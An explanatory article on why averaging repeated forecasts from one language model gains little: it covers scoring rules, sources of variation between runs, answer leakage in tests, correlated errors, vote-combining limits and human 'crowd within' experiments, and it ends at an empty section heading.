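# Averaging repeated forecasts from one language model, and why they are not a crowd

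## Forecasts, scores and why one model gives different answers

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. Researchers and companies use these models to forecast events by asking for the probability that something will happen by a given date. When they ask the same question again, the probability usually changes a little. Many forecasting systems are therefore designed to ask several times and average the replies, in the hope that the average will be more accurate than a single reply.

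Take a question that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, drew from a 2025 forecasting tournament. Before July 1, 2025, will the chat company Discord announce that it is planning an IPO, a first sale of its shares to the public? Suppose someone puts this real question ten times to one model and gets these ten invented probabilities:

0.12, 0.15, 0.10, 0.18, 0.14, 0.12, 0.16, 0.13, 0.30, 0.10

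Their average is 0.15. The question resolved "no", so the first answer, 0.12, was slightly closer than the average. But a person who asked only once could just as easily have got the 0.30.

A forecast is a probability between 0 and 1 given to a yes/no event before anyone knows the outcome. A run is one complete answer from a model to one question, including any searching the model does. The list above contains ten runs.

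### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.15 for Discord scores 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. If the company had announced an IPO, the same forecast would have scored 0.85 squared, or about 0.72. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

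The ten Discord runs, scored individually, average 0.0256. The averaged forecast's score is better than that by only 0.003, and six of the ten runs scored better than the averaged forecast.

Log loss is the main alternative to the Brier score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For Discord the forecaster gave 0.85 to "no", so the log loss is 0.16; if the answer had been "yes", it would have been 1.90. A forecast of 50% always gives 0.69. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster says 0.01 and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98, just short of its maximum of 1, while log loss is 4.6 and would be infinite for a forecast of 0. For that reason Aitchison and colleagues keep every combined forecast between 0.05 and 0.95. They report their results in the baseline score of the forecasting platform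 Metaculus, which rescales log loss so that higher is better, with 0 points for saying 50% and 100 for being certain and right. On that scale 0.15 for Discord scores about 77 points, and would have scored about -174 had the answer been "yes".

Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) add that such scores reward both calibration and forecasts that move away from the middle when the evidence allows it.

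Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example that about 70% of events with a forecast of 0.7 should happen. They measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by size and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% did, so a forecast of 0.75 for every trial would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.185, but would not distinguish the trials likely to stop from the rest. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash separated completed trials from stopped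 ones much better than chance, but it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of them and scored 0.223, worse than the constant forecast. A fitted rescaling of the same answers lowered the score to 0.148, so the answers contained useful information but were poorly calibrated.

Repeating a question doesn't by itself show whether a model is calibrated. Ten answers clustered near 0.15 on the Discord question show that the model is consistent, but events of this kind may still happen more or less often than 15% of the time.

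### Where the differences between runs come from

Part of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the model writes, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains step by step. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine then picks the next token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At a low temperature the routine nearly always picks the most likely token, at a high temperature it picks less likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

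One different word can change a forecast, because the model often writes out its reasoning before giving a number, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early "however" can lead to a different argument or, if the model can search the web, a different search.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of this variation, and not every provider allows it. Fezzi could set the temperature for Gemini 3.6 Flash but not for Claude Opus 5.5. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

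The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When the researchers swapped in routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Few users of a commercial model have that option. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns against the common assumption that a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed (the starting point for the random draws) are enough to make results repeatable.

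Search is the next source of variation, and it may well be the most important one for forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which each run chooses its own searches, using the results of one to pick the next. Two runs can therefore read quite different things. The researchers attribute the instability of single runs to missed key information, anchoring to a wrong base rate (how often events of that sort happen in general) and occasional random outliers. The invented 0.30 for Discord could come from a run that found one rumour about bankers and gave it substantial weight. The web also changes between runs, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

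Some experiments remove the variation that comes from research. Aitchison and colleagues researched each question once, in advance, and gave every run the same material, so their repeated runs differ only through sampling and computation. "Ten runs" can therefore mean ten separate investigations or ten forecasts from the same material, and averaging has more variation to smooth out in the first case.

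Finally, the person asking can change the prompt, the text used to put the question to the model. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists many variants, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for three answers reached by three different lines of reasoning, and simply repeating the question. Changing the prompt is deliberate, but it also yields several forecasts from one model. A forecast that combines several runs of one model is a single-model ensemble, whether or not the prompt varies.

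*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports how much forecasts varied across five complete runs on each of 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.041 per question for GPT-5.4 and 0.039 for GPT-5.4-mini, and it stayed below 0.10 on 94–96% of the questions. The standard deviation of the Discord forecasts is a little under 0.06, which is higher than average but not unusual. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made a forecast three times from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of all the variation, and differences between repeated calls accounted for only about 4%.

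Those figures seem to conflict with Alur and colleagues' description of single runs as unstable, but the systems differ. The Polymarket test used a structured procedure in which the model weighs the evidence factor by factor, which probably keeps the runs closer together than open-ended search does. The average spread can also be small even when an occasional run is far off, and the Brier score penalizes such runs heavily because it squares the error. The 0.30 run alone accounts for more than a third of the ten Discord runs' combined Brier penalty.

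### Three ways to average

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by how many there are, which for Discord is 0.15. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted. With an even number of forecasts, it is halfway between the middle two, here 0.135. A trimmed mean drops some of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Dropping the 0.30 and one of the 0.10s leaves eight forecasts, which average 0.1375.

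The mean and median differ only because of the 0.30 forecast. The mean counts it in full, while the median would be the same if that run had given 0.90. Ignoring the outlier was right this time, but it would have been wrong if that run had been the only one to find the decisive news story.

### Test questions and leaked answers

Three kinds of test turn up again and again:

- Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems forecast new questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the size of its AI benchmark at about 300 questions; the Discord question comes from the edition for the second quarter of 2025.
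- ForecastBench keeps collecting open questions from markets, forecasting platforms and datasets, and scores the forecasts as the answers come in. Its comparison with people used 200 questions, with 20 random ones for each participant.
- On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as the traders' joint probability. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the Grok 4 model would come out just after July 4, the market's probability of a release that year jumped to 95–99%.

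The cleanest way to score a model's forecasts is to ask about events that are still open and wait for the outcomes, but this takes months. Researchers therefore often use questions with known answers and try to limit the model to information available on some past date. The risk is leakage, which occurs when the model has access to the outcome of a test question through its training data or through search. A model with such access isn't forecasting, and its score is a poor guide to how well it would predict next year's events.

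It is hard to keep the answer to a past question out of a forecasting test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018. The results still featured the city's virology institute prominently, which would rarely have happened in a search made before the pandemic. Stated training cutoffs are also imprecise. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 said it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, in line with its official cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, though the researchers acknowledge that it could have guessed. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question, written in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to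 be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it has to be "no".

Fezzi's study of cancer trials shows how much leakage can matter with recent models. Given only a trial's design, with its title and registry number removed, the four models returned the exact registry number for 43–69% of the trials. Fezzi measured skill by how often a completed trial gets a higher forecast than a stopped one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the older trials, even without an enrolment figure that revealed many outcomes, but 0.647 on 136 trials whose status became final after its training cutoff. The later trials may be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Careful work can limit leakage, as Alur and colleagues found when they estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information. Replacing the forecast on every heavily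 suspect question with 0.5 raised their Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

Leakage can distort a test of averaging. If the model remembers an outcome, it will tend to use that knowledge in every run, so the runs agree and score well, and averaging has nothing to improve. If search results reveal the outcome, they may do so in only three runs out of ten. The average then scores better than a typical run because it includes forecasts made with the answer available.

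### Galton's ox

The idea that averaging guesses can improve accuracy is much older than language models. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 entries from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers, and Galton supposed that others relied on hearsay and fancy. He reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and an actual weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the actual weight was 1,197, which was also the mean guess to the nearest pound. About half the individual guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds.

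*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) still opens with the ox to illustrate how combining many judgments can bring them closer to the truth than one alone. The simplest explanation, and the first that comes to mind according to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), is that some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that too much of the evidence for crowd wisdom consists of anecdotes like this one. It also notes that a median automatically beats about half the guesses, because every guess on the side away from the truth is further off than the median.

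Ten runs of one model are less independent than ten visitors to the Plymouth show. The runs share the same training text and learned parameters, and often the same few news articles, while each visitor had their own experience with cattle. If that training left the model with too low an estimate of how often companies like Discord go public, every run starts from the same error, and no average of ten forecasts between 0.10 and 0.30 can reach 0.60.

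## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging more runs brings the forecast closer to the average the model would give over infinitely many runs. For the Brier score, a short calculation separates the error in that long-run average from the error that averaging removes.

### The three parts of a Brier score

Take one yes/no question. Let q be the probability that the event will happen, given everything a forecaster could find out on the day. Nobody ever observes q, only whether the event happened, but the calculation needs it. Let m be the mean of the forecasts that a model would give over endless runs, and s their standard deviation. Someone takes n independent runs and averages them. The gap between that average and the outcome is the sum of three smaller gaps:

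average − outcome = (average − m) + (m − q) + (q − outcome)

The Brier score is the square of this sum. Squaring it gives the squares of the three gaps plus some cross-products. In expectation the cross-products are zero, because the runs average m, the outcome averages q, and the way the runs happen to scatter has nothing to do with whether the event happens. (Leakage breaks the last condition, since runs that find the answer scatter towards it.) What remains is:

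expected Brier score = q(1−q) + (m−q)² + s²/n

The term q(1−q) comes from chance in the outcome. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is one half, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (m−q)² is the error shared by the model's runs, which remains in every average of them. The term s²/n is the run-to-run variance left after averaging n runs, and it is the only term that shrinks as n grows.

Suppose q is 0.30 and a model's runs average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Chance adds 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to the expected score, and the error shared by all runs adds (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04. For a single run, the variation between runs adds another 0.10² = 0.01, for a total of 0.260. Averaging ten runs reduces that last term to 0.001 and the expected score to 0.251. With more runs, the expected score approaches 0.250, the same score a person would get by answering 50% without reading the question.

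The first few runs bring most of the benefit. Averaging two runs removes half of the run-to-run variance, averaging five removes 80%, and averaging ten removes 90%. But there is often little variance to remove. In the Polymarket test, GPT-5.4's standard deviation of 0.041 gives a run-to-run variance of 0.0017, so even averaging unlimited runs would improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.002. If the model's mean is off by 0.10, that error worsens the score by 0.01, about six times as much.

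"Shared error" can be a slightly misleading name when each run does its own research. If one run in ten finds a news story that justifies a forecast of 0.80, while the other nine miss it and answer 0.10, the long-run mean is 0.17. If q is 0.80, the expected score is 0.60 for a single run and 0.56 for the average of endlessly many runs. Averaging improves the score, but it also dilutes the forecasts that were right. The formula counts the whole distance from 0.17 to 0.80 as shared error, although one run in ten doesn't have it. Better search would reduce that error, but more runs of the same search would leave the long-run mean at 0.17.

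### Adding a second model

The table shows scores for the average of two runs, one from the model whose runs average 0.50 when q is 0.30 and one from a different model. It assumes that every model has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.10 and that the runs scatter independently. Each score includes the 0.21 due to chance.

| Forecasts averaged | Shared error | Run-to-run variance | Expected Brier score |
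|---|---|---|---|
| One run, mean 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.2600 |
| Two runs, mean 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.2550 |
| Ten runs, mean 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0010 | 0.2510 |
| Endless runs, mean 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| One run at mean 0.50, one at 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.2175 |
| One run at mean 0.50, one at 0.40 | 0.0225 | 0.0050 | 0.2375 |
| One run at mean 0.50, one at 0.48 | 0.0361 | 0.0050 | 0.2511 |

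Averaging in one run of a second model, whose mean forecast is 0.20, lowers the score to 0.2175. That is far better than the first model could do with any number of runs, and better than the second model's single-run score of 0.230. The first model's mean is 0.20 too high and the second's is 0.10 too low, so averaging cancels much of the error.

A model with a mean of 0.40 is as accurate as the one with a mean of 0.20, since both are off by 0.10 and score 0.230 alone. But the 0.40 model's error is in the same direction as the first model's. Together they score 0.2375, which is worse than the 0.40 model alone, so anyone who knew this would drop the first model.

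Adding the second model gains almost nothing if its mean is 0.48. The pair scores 0.2511, against 0.2550 for two runs of the first model, and the difference comes entirely from the 0.02 gap between the means. If the second model's mean were also 0.50, adding it would improve the score, regardless of who built it, by exactly as much as another run of the first.

Nobody can choose partners this way on a single question, because nobody knows q. But people may be able to learn whether two forecasters tend to err in the same direction over many questions.

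### Ten forecasts that count as one or two

Call the difference between a forecast and q its error. Over a large set of questions, suppose that each forecaster's errors average zero and have the same variance, and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n forecasters' errors is then:

variance × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The formula comes from adding n variances and n(n−1) covariances, where each covariance equals ρ times the variance, and dividing the sum by n². When ρ is zero, it reduces to the variance divided by n. When ρ is positive, the variance of the average never falls below ρ times the variance of a single forecaster, however many forecasters are added.

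A more intuitive way to put this is to ask how many independent forecasters would do as well. That effective number is:

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 2 forecasters | 5 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 | none |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
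| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.50, a hundred forecasters are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Runs of one model are independent given the question but correlated across questions, so this applies to them even though the earlier calculation correctly treated them as independent. Suppose a model's long-run mean is 0.20 too high on half of the questions and 0.20 too low on the other half, and that s is again 0.10. If you know the model's mean on a question, a high run doesn't help you predict whether the next run will be above or below that mean. But suppose you draw a question at random and learn only that one run was far too high. The model's mean on that question is probably too high, so you should expect the next run to be too high as well.

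That correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, here 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. Ten runs therefore count as 1.22 independent forecasters. Dividing the total variance of 0.05 by 1.22 gives 0.041, which matches the earlier sum of 0.04 from shared error and 0.001 from the remaining run-to-run variance.

The idea of an equivalent number of independent sources predates language models by decades. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modeled sources' estimation errors with a joint distribution, mainly the multivariate normal, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the resulting upper limits "remarkably low". The value of each further source can also fall quickly. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein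 (1991) set out to explain this result intuitively, and wrote that a correlated expert usually adds very little to the experts already consulted.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or past sales, plus random noise. In their model, two experts' opinions correlate more strongly when the cues are correlated with each other, when there are more cues, when the experts weight them similarly, and when either expert's opinion contains less noise. In one of their examples, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine received the same five pieces of information and forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen people were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

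The 0.60 in that example is a correlation between forecasts, not between errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are near the truth, and their agreement does no harm. The decomposition uses the correlation between errors, which is harder to measure because nobody observes q. The CFO survey test has the same limitation. The 4% of variation between repeated calls implies a correlation of about 0.96 between two forecasts from the same input, which is strong evidence that the calls were repetitive but doesn't measure how much error they shared.

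Two runs that read the same material and weight it identically are a limiting case of Broomell and Budescu's model. The correlation between their opinions is 1/(1+δ), where δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noise-free opinion. Only adding noise to each opinion can lower that correlation.

The effective number of forecasters can rise while the forecast gets worse. For the model that is 0.20 too high or too low, raising the temperature might double the run-to-run standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.20. The error correlation would then fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and ten runs would count as 1.82 forecasters instead of 1.22. But on the question with q at 0.30, the expected score worsens from 0.260 to 0.290 for a single run and from 0.251 to 0.254 for the ten-run average. The effective number is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy of the individual forecasts.

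Low correlation between forecasters matters more, relative to individual accuracy, as a group grows. Suppose forecasters of type A each have an error variance of 0.04 and an error correlation of 0.80 with one another, while type B has a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.30. The average of two As has a lower error variance than the average of two Bs (0.036 against 0.039), but with three of each, the Bs have the lower variance (0.032 against 0.035). In very large groups, the variance approaches 0.018 for B and 0.032 for A. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the general rule for groups that can mix types. In small groups the most accurate type should be in the majority, and in large groups the type whose members' errors covary least with one another should dominate. The best model to average over two runs may therefore not be the best to average over fifty.

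Broomell and Budescu recount a theorem of Wallsten and Diederich about judges who each report a probability with some random variation. If the judgments are independent once the true outcome is fixed, the average gets steadily better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't as judges are added. If the judges all share one underlying probability and differ only by random variation, this benefit of a large group disappears. Ten runs of one model on the same material come close to the shared-probability case. Averaging them can still improve the Brier score a little by reducing noise, but the average converges to the model's underlying probability.

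*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that when forecasters hold different information and use it accurately, no rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast, such as a plain average, is efficient in practice. This is one argument for extremizing.

### A floor for votes

The formulas so far apply to averages of probabilities, but many systems instead ask models for true-or-false answers and combine the votes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that the error from combining correlated votes also has a floor, even with the best possible combining rule.

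Their model gives each voter a hidden score on each question:

hidden score = √ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × own noise

U is the same for all the voters and can be thought of as how easy the question is. Both U and each voter's own noise follow a standard normal distribution. A voter answers wrongly when the hidden score falls below a threshold, which is set to match that voter's overall error rate. If ρ is zero, the voters err independently, and if ρ is one, they all fail on the same questions.

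Now let the number of voters grow without limit. Their individual noise cancels, and the share of wrong votes depends only on U. When U is low enough, more than half of them are wrong. No combining rule can recover from that, because from the outside it looks just like a question on which most of them are right. If each voter has accuracy α, above one half, the probability of landing on such a question is:

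Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Turkmen and colleagues call this result saturation.

If each voter is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 6% when ρ is 0.30, 13% when it is 0.55 and 19% when it is 0.90. At 0.90, an infinite number of voters would lower the error rate only from 20% to about 19%.

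The researchers estimated the average correlations of 0.55 and 0.90 from real models. They gave twelve models, including GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 4,183 validation questions of MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. They turned each question into two true-or-false questions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The correlation averaged 0.55 on these questions, with roughly 0.7–0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4–0.5 between families. It averaged 0.90 on IMDB film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative with 91–96% accuracy. All of these models are older than those in use in December 2026. The ρ in this theorem is a correlation between hidden scores, so it doesn't belong in the effective-number formula.

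The theorem also assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation, which the family pattern contradicts. But a simulation with the separately fitted correlations reproduced quite well how often several models failed on the same medical question. In both the real and the simulated data, nine or more of the twelve models were rarely wrong on the same question.

On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the researchers' best selection method reached an error rate of 14.1% with six models, but every method had an error rate of about 17.1% with all thirteen. The error rate rose because the combining rule had too few examples to learn from. It used past examples to estimate the right answer for each possible pattern of votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 examples, so many patterns were too rare for a reliable estimate. The increase is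 not an example of saturation because, under the theorem, errors can level off but not rise.

### Why disagreement is not a goal in itself

If shared error is the problem, it is tempting to look for forecasts that disagree. The usual support for this is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for groups of neural networks, with a measure of disagreement that they called ambiguity. Aitchison and colleagues write it out for yes/no forecasts. For any set of forecasts and any outcome:

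squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. For the ten Discord forecasts, the members' average error is 0.0256 and the spread is 0.0031. The difference, 0.0225, is the score of the averaged forecast.

The proof starts by writing each member's error as its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the outcome. Squaring this sum and adding over the members cancels the cross-products, because distances from an average sum to zero. The identity holds on every question and needs no assumption about independence or correlation. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' mean squared error, though it may well be larger than the best member's. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

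Something similar is true of other scores. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves exact decompositions with a diversity term for a wide range of losses, including cross-entropy, which is log loss for a yes/no forecast. On the Discord question, the average log loss of the ten runs is 0.165, and the log loss of their averaged forecast is 0.163.

The spread in this identity doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone with ten forecasts can calculate, before the event, exactly how many Brier points lower the average will score than a typical run. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that, since a squared error can't be negative, the forecasts' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. If a model's runs on a question have a standard deviation of 0.30, their average Brier score will be at least 0.09 whatever the outcome, but a small spread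 doesn't limit how large the error can be.

The identity can't show that adding spread makes the average better, although people often read it that way. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, teaches it as the diversity prediction theorem, in the form "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". A quick reader could conclude that more diversity must mean less crowd error. In one lecture, Page explained the madness of crowds along these lines, saying that a large crowd error requires a large average error and low diversity.

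Mathematical critics of the theorem object that this doesn't follow. The average error and the diversity come from the same set of forecasts, so changing one generally changes the other. The crowd error is large whenever the average error is much larger than the diversity, however large the diversity is. Suppose two people forecast the Discord announcement, which never came, at 0.10 and 0.20. Their average error is 0.025, the diversity is 0.0025 and the crowd error is 0.0225. If the second forecast is 0.90 instead, the diversity is 64 times as large, at 0.16, but the average error rises to 0.41 and the crowd error to 0.25.

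The critics are right about the algebra, and Page agrees in *The Diversity Bonus*. The book warns that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals, because a very diverse group must also have a high average error. Page's slides give a more useful formula, in which the expected error of an average is the squared bias, plus the variance divided by n, plus (n−1)/n times the covariance. The formula separates variance from covariance, which the word "diversity" conflates. Lower covariance between forecasters' errors reduces the expected error of the average, while higher variance increases it, though by less as n grows.

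Raising the variance between runs of one model raises the members' average error by the same amount, but raises the expected spread by only (n−1)/n of that amount. The ensemble's error is the average error minus the spread, so it rises by 1/n of the added variance. With ten runs and s at 0.10, the members' average error is 0.260, the spread is 0.009 and the ensemble's error is 0.251. With s at 0.20, the figures are 0.290, 0.036 and 0.254, so the spread quadruples but the forecast gets slightly worse. Varied prompts or separate searches can do better than this only if they also move the long-run mean towards q or introduce errors in different directions.

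Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but only after stating the condition that the individual errors must not increase. Their experiment shows why the condition matters. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different set of examples from each network to make them differ. Withholding 40 examples gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, because the extra disagreement only made up for each network having learned from less data. They added that in other set-ups the curve of ensemble error against the number of examples withheld could take almost any form.

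More recent researchers mostly accept this lesson. Wood and colleagues argue against maximizing diversity, which they treat as one quantity to trade off against bias and variance. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and explicitly distinguishes it from spread among the estimates. *Forecasting*, a broad review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), likewise recommends diverse methods because their errors are less correlated.

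Turkmen and colleagues' medical experiment suggests how much this mistake affects accuracy. They compared several ways of choosing which models should vote. Taking the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as the best single model, which was wrong on 16.9% of the questions in one of the runs. A method that penalized models for repeating others' answers soon brought in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, which were right only about two thirds of the time. Its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%, slightly worse than choosing for accuracy alone. Their own method measured how much information about the right answer each model added to that from the models already chosen. It picked strong models from different families and reached 16.3% with five, an improvement of less than one percentage point on the best single model.

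## One person asked many times, and many people asked once

If people's guesses scattered evenly around the truth, one person could replace a crowd by guessing several times and averaging the results, as *Wisdom of crowds* points out. Psychologists tested this idea long before anyone averaged runs of a language model. Several estimates of the same quantity by one person are called an inner crowd, and they are the closest human equivalent of a single-model ensemble.

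### A second guess, at once or three weeks later

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people online eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked the participants for a second, different answer to each question. One group answered again immediately and another after three weeks. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Leuven in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), having registered their design and analysis in advance. The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

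| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Gain over first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

The average beat the first guess in all four groups. Second guesses were worse than first guesses, so people probably hadn't looked up the answers in between. But squaring the errors makes the gains look larger than they are. A mean squared error of 555 corresponds to a typical miss of 23.6 percentage points, and 508 to one of 22.5. In two other attempts at the immediate version, averaging improved on the first guess by only about 4% and 2%, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

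The benefit of waiting between guesses is less clear, and Steegen and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The delay doubled the gain over the first guess in the original experiment but hardly changed it in the replication. When the gain was measured against the second guess, delay had a significant benefit only in the replication.

A reader survey by the blog Astral Codex Ten tested the same idea with far more people but only one question, the distance from Paris to Moscow. According to *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, the first guesses of 6,942 readers were off by 918 km on average. Averaging the guesses of two random readers reduced the error to 714 km. Averaging a reader's own two guesses gave an error of 916 km with the ordinary mean and 940 km with the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Without the absurd answers, the ordinary mean improved on the first guess by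 13 km, and the geometric mean was still worse.

### Assuming that the first guess was wrong

A second guess may gain little because people base it on the same knowledge as the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to change that with a technique they called dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Afterwards, 51 of them simply guessed again. The other 50, who used the technique, looked at their first answers and were told to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether they had guessed too high or too low, and guess again. To encourage bold second guesses, the researchers counted only the better of these students' two guesses towards winning an iPod.

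Averaging in a second guess can help even if that guess is worse than the first. Suppose something happened in 1800 and a student first says 1810. A second guess of 1780 is twice as far off, but the average is 1795, which halves the original error. When the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, the average beats the first guess as long as the second is less than three times as far off. When they fall on the same side, the average beats the first guess only if the second is closer to the truth.

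Averaging a student's two guesses improved on the first by an average of 0.3% when the student simply guessed again and 4.1% when the student argued against the first answer. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's gained 7.1%. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth in 7.9% of cases for students who simply guessed again, 13.6% for those who argued against their first answer, and 17.6% for pairs of different students. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's own contrary opinion was worth half as much as somebody else's opinion. To check that the iPod rule wasn't responsible, they tested another 50 students under the same rule without telling them to argue against their first answer, and the gain was only 0.7%.

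White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no benefit from the instruction. The original measure took the median of each student's 40 improvements. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer about 20% of the time, and each repeat counted as an improvement of zero. The median was exactly zero for 29 of those 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. This error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126.

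Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their own measure by arguing that people really are reluctant to change an answer, and that the technique is meant to overcome this reluctance. That seems fair, but an advantage that disappears under another sensible measure is weak evidence that arguing with yourself works better than guessing again.

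### A million guesses at a casino

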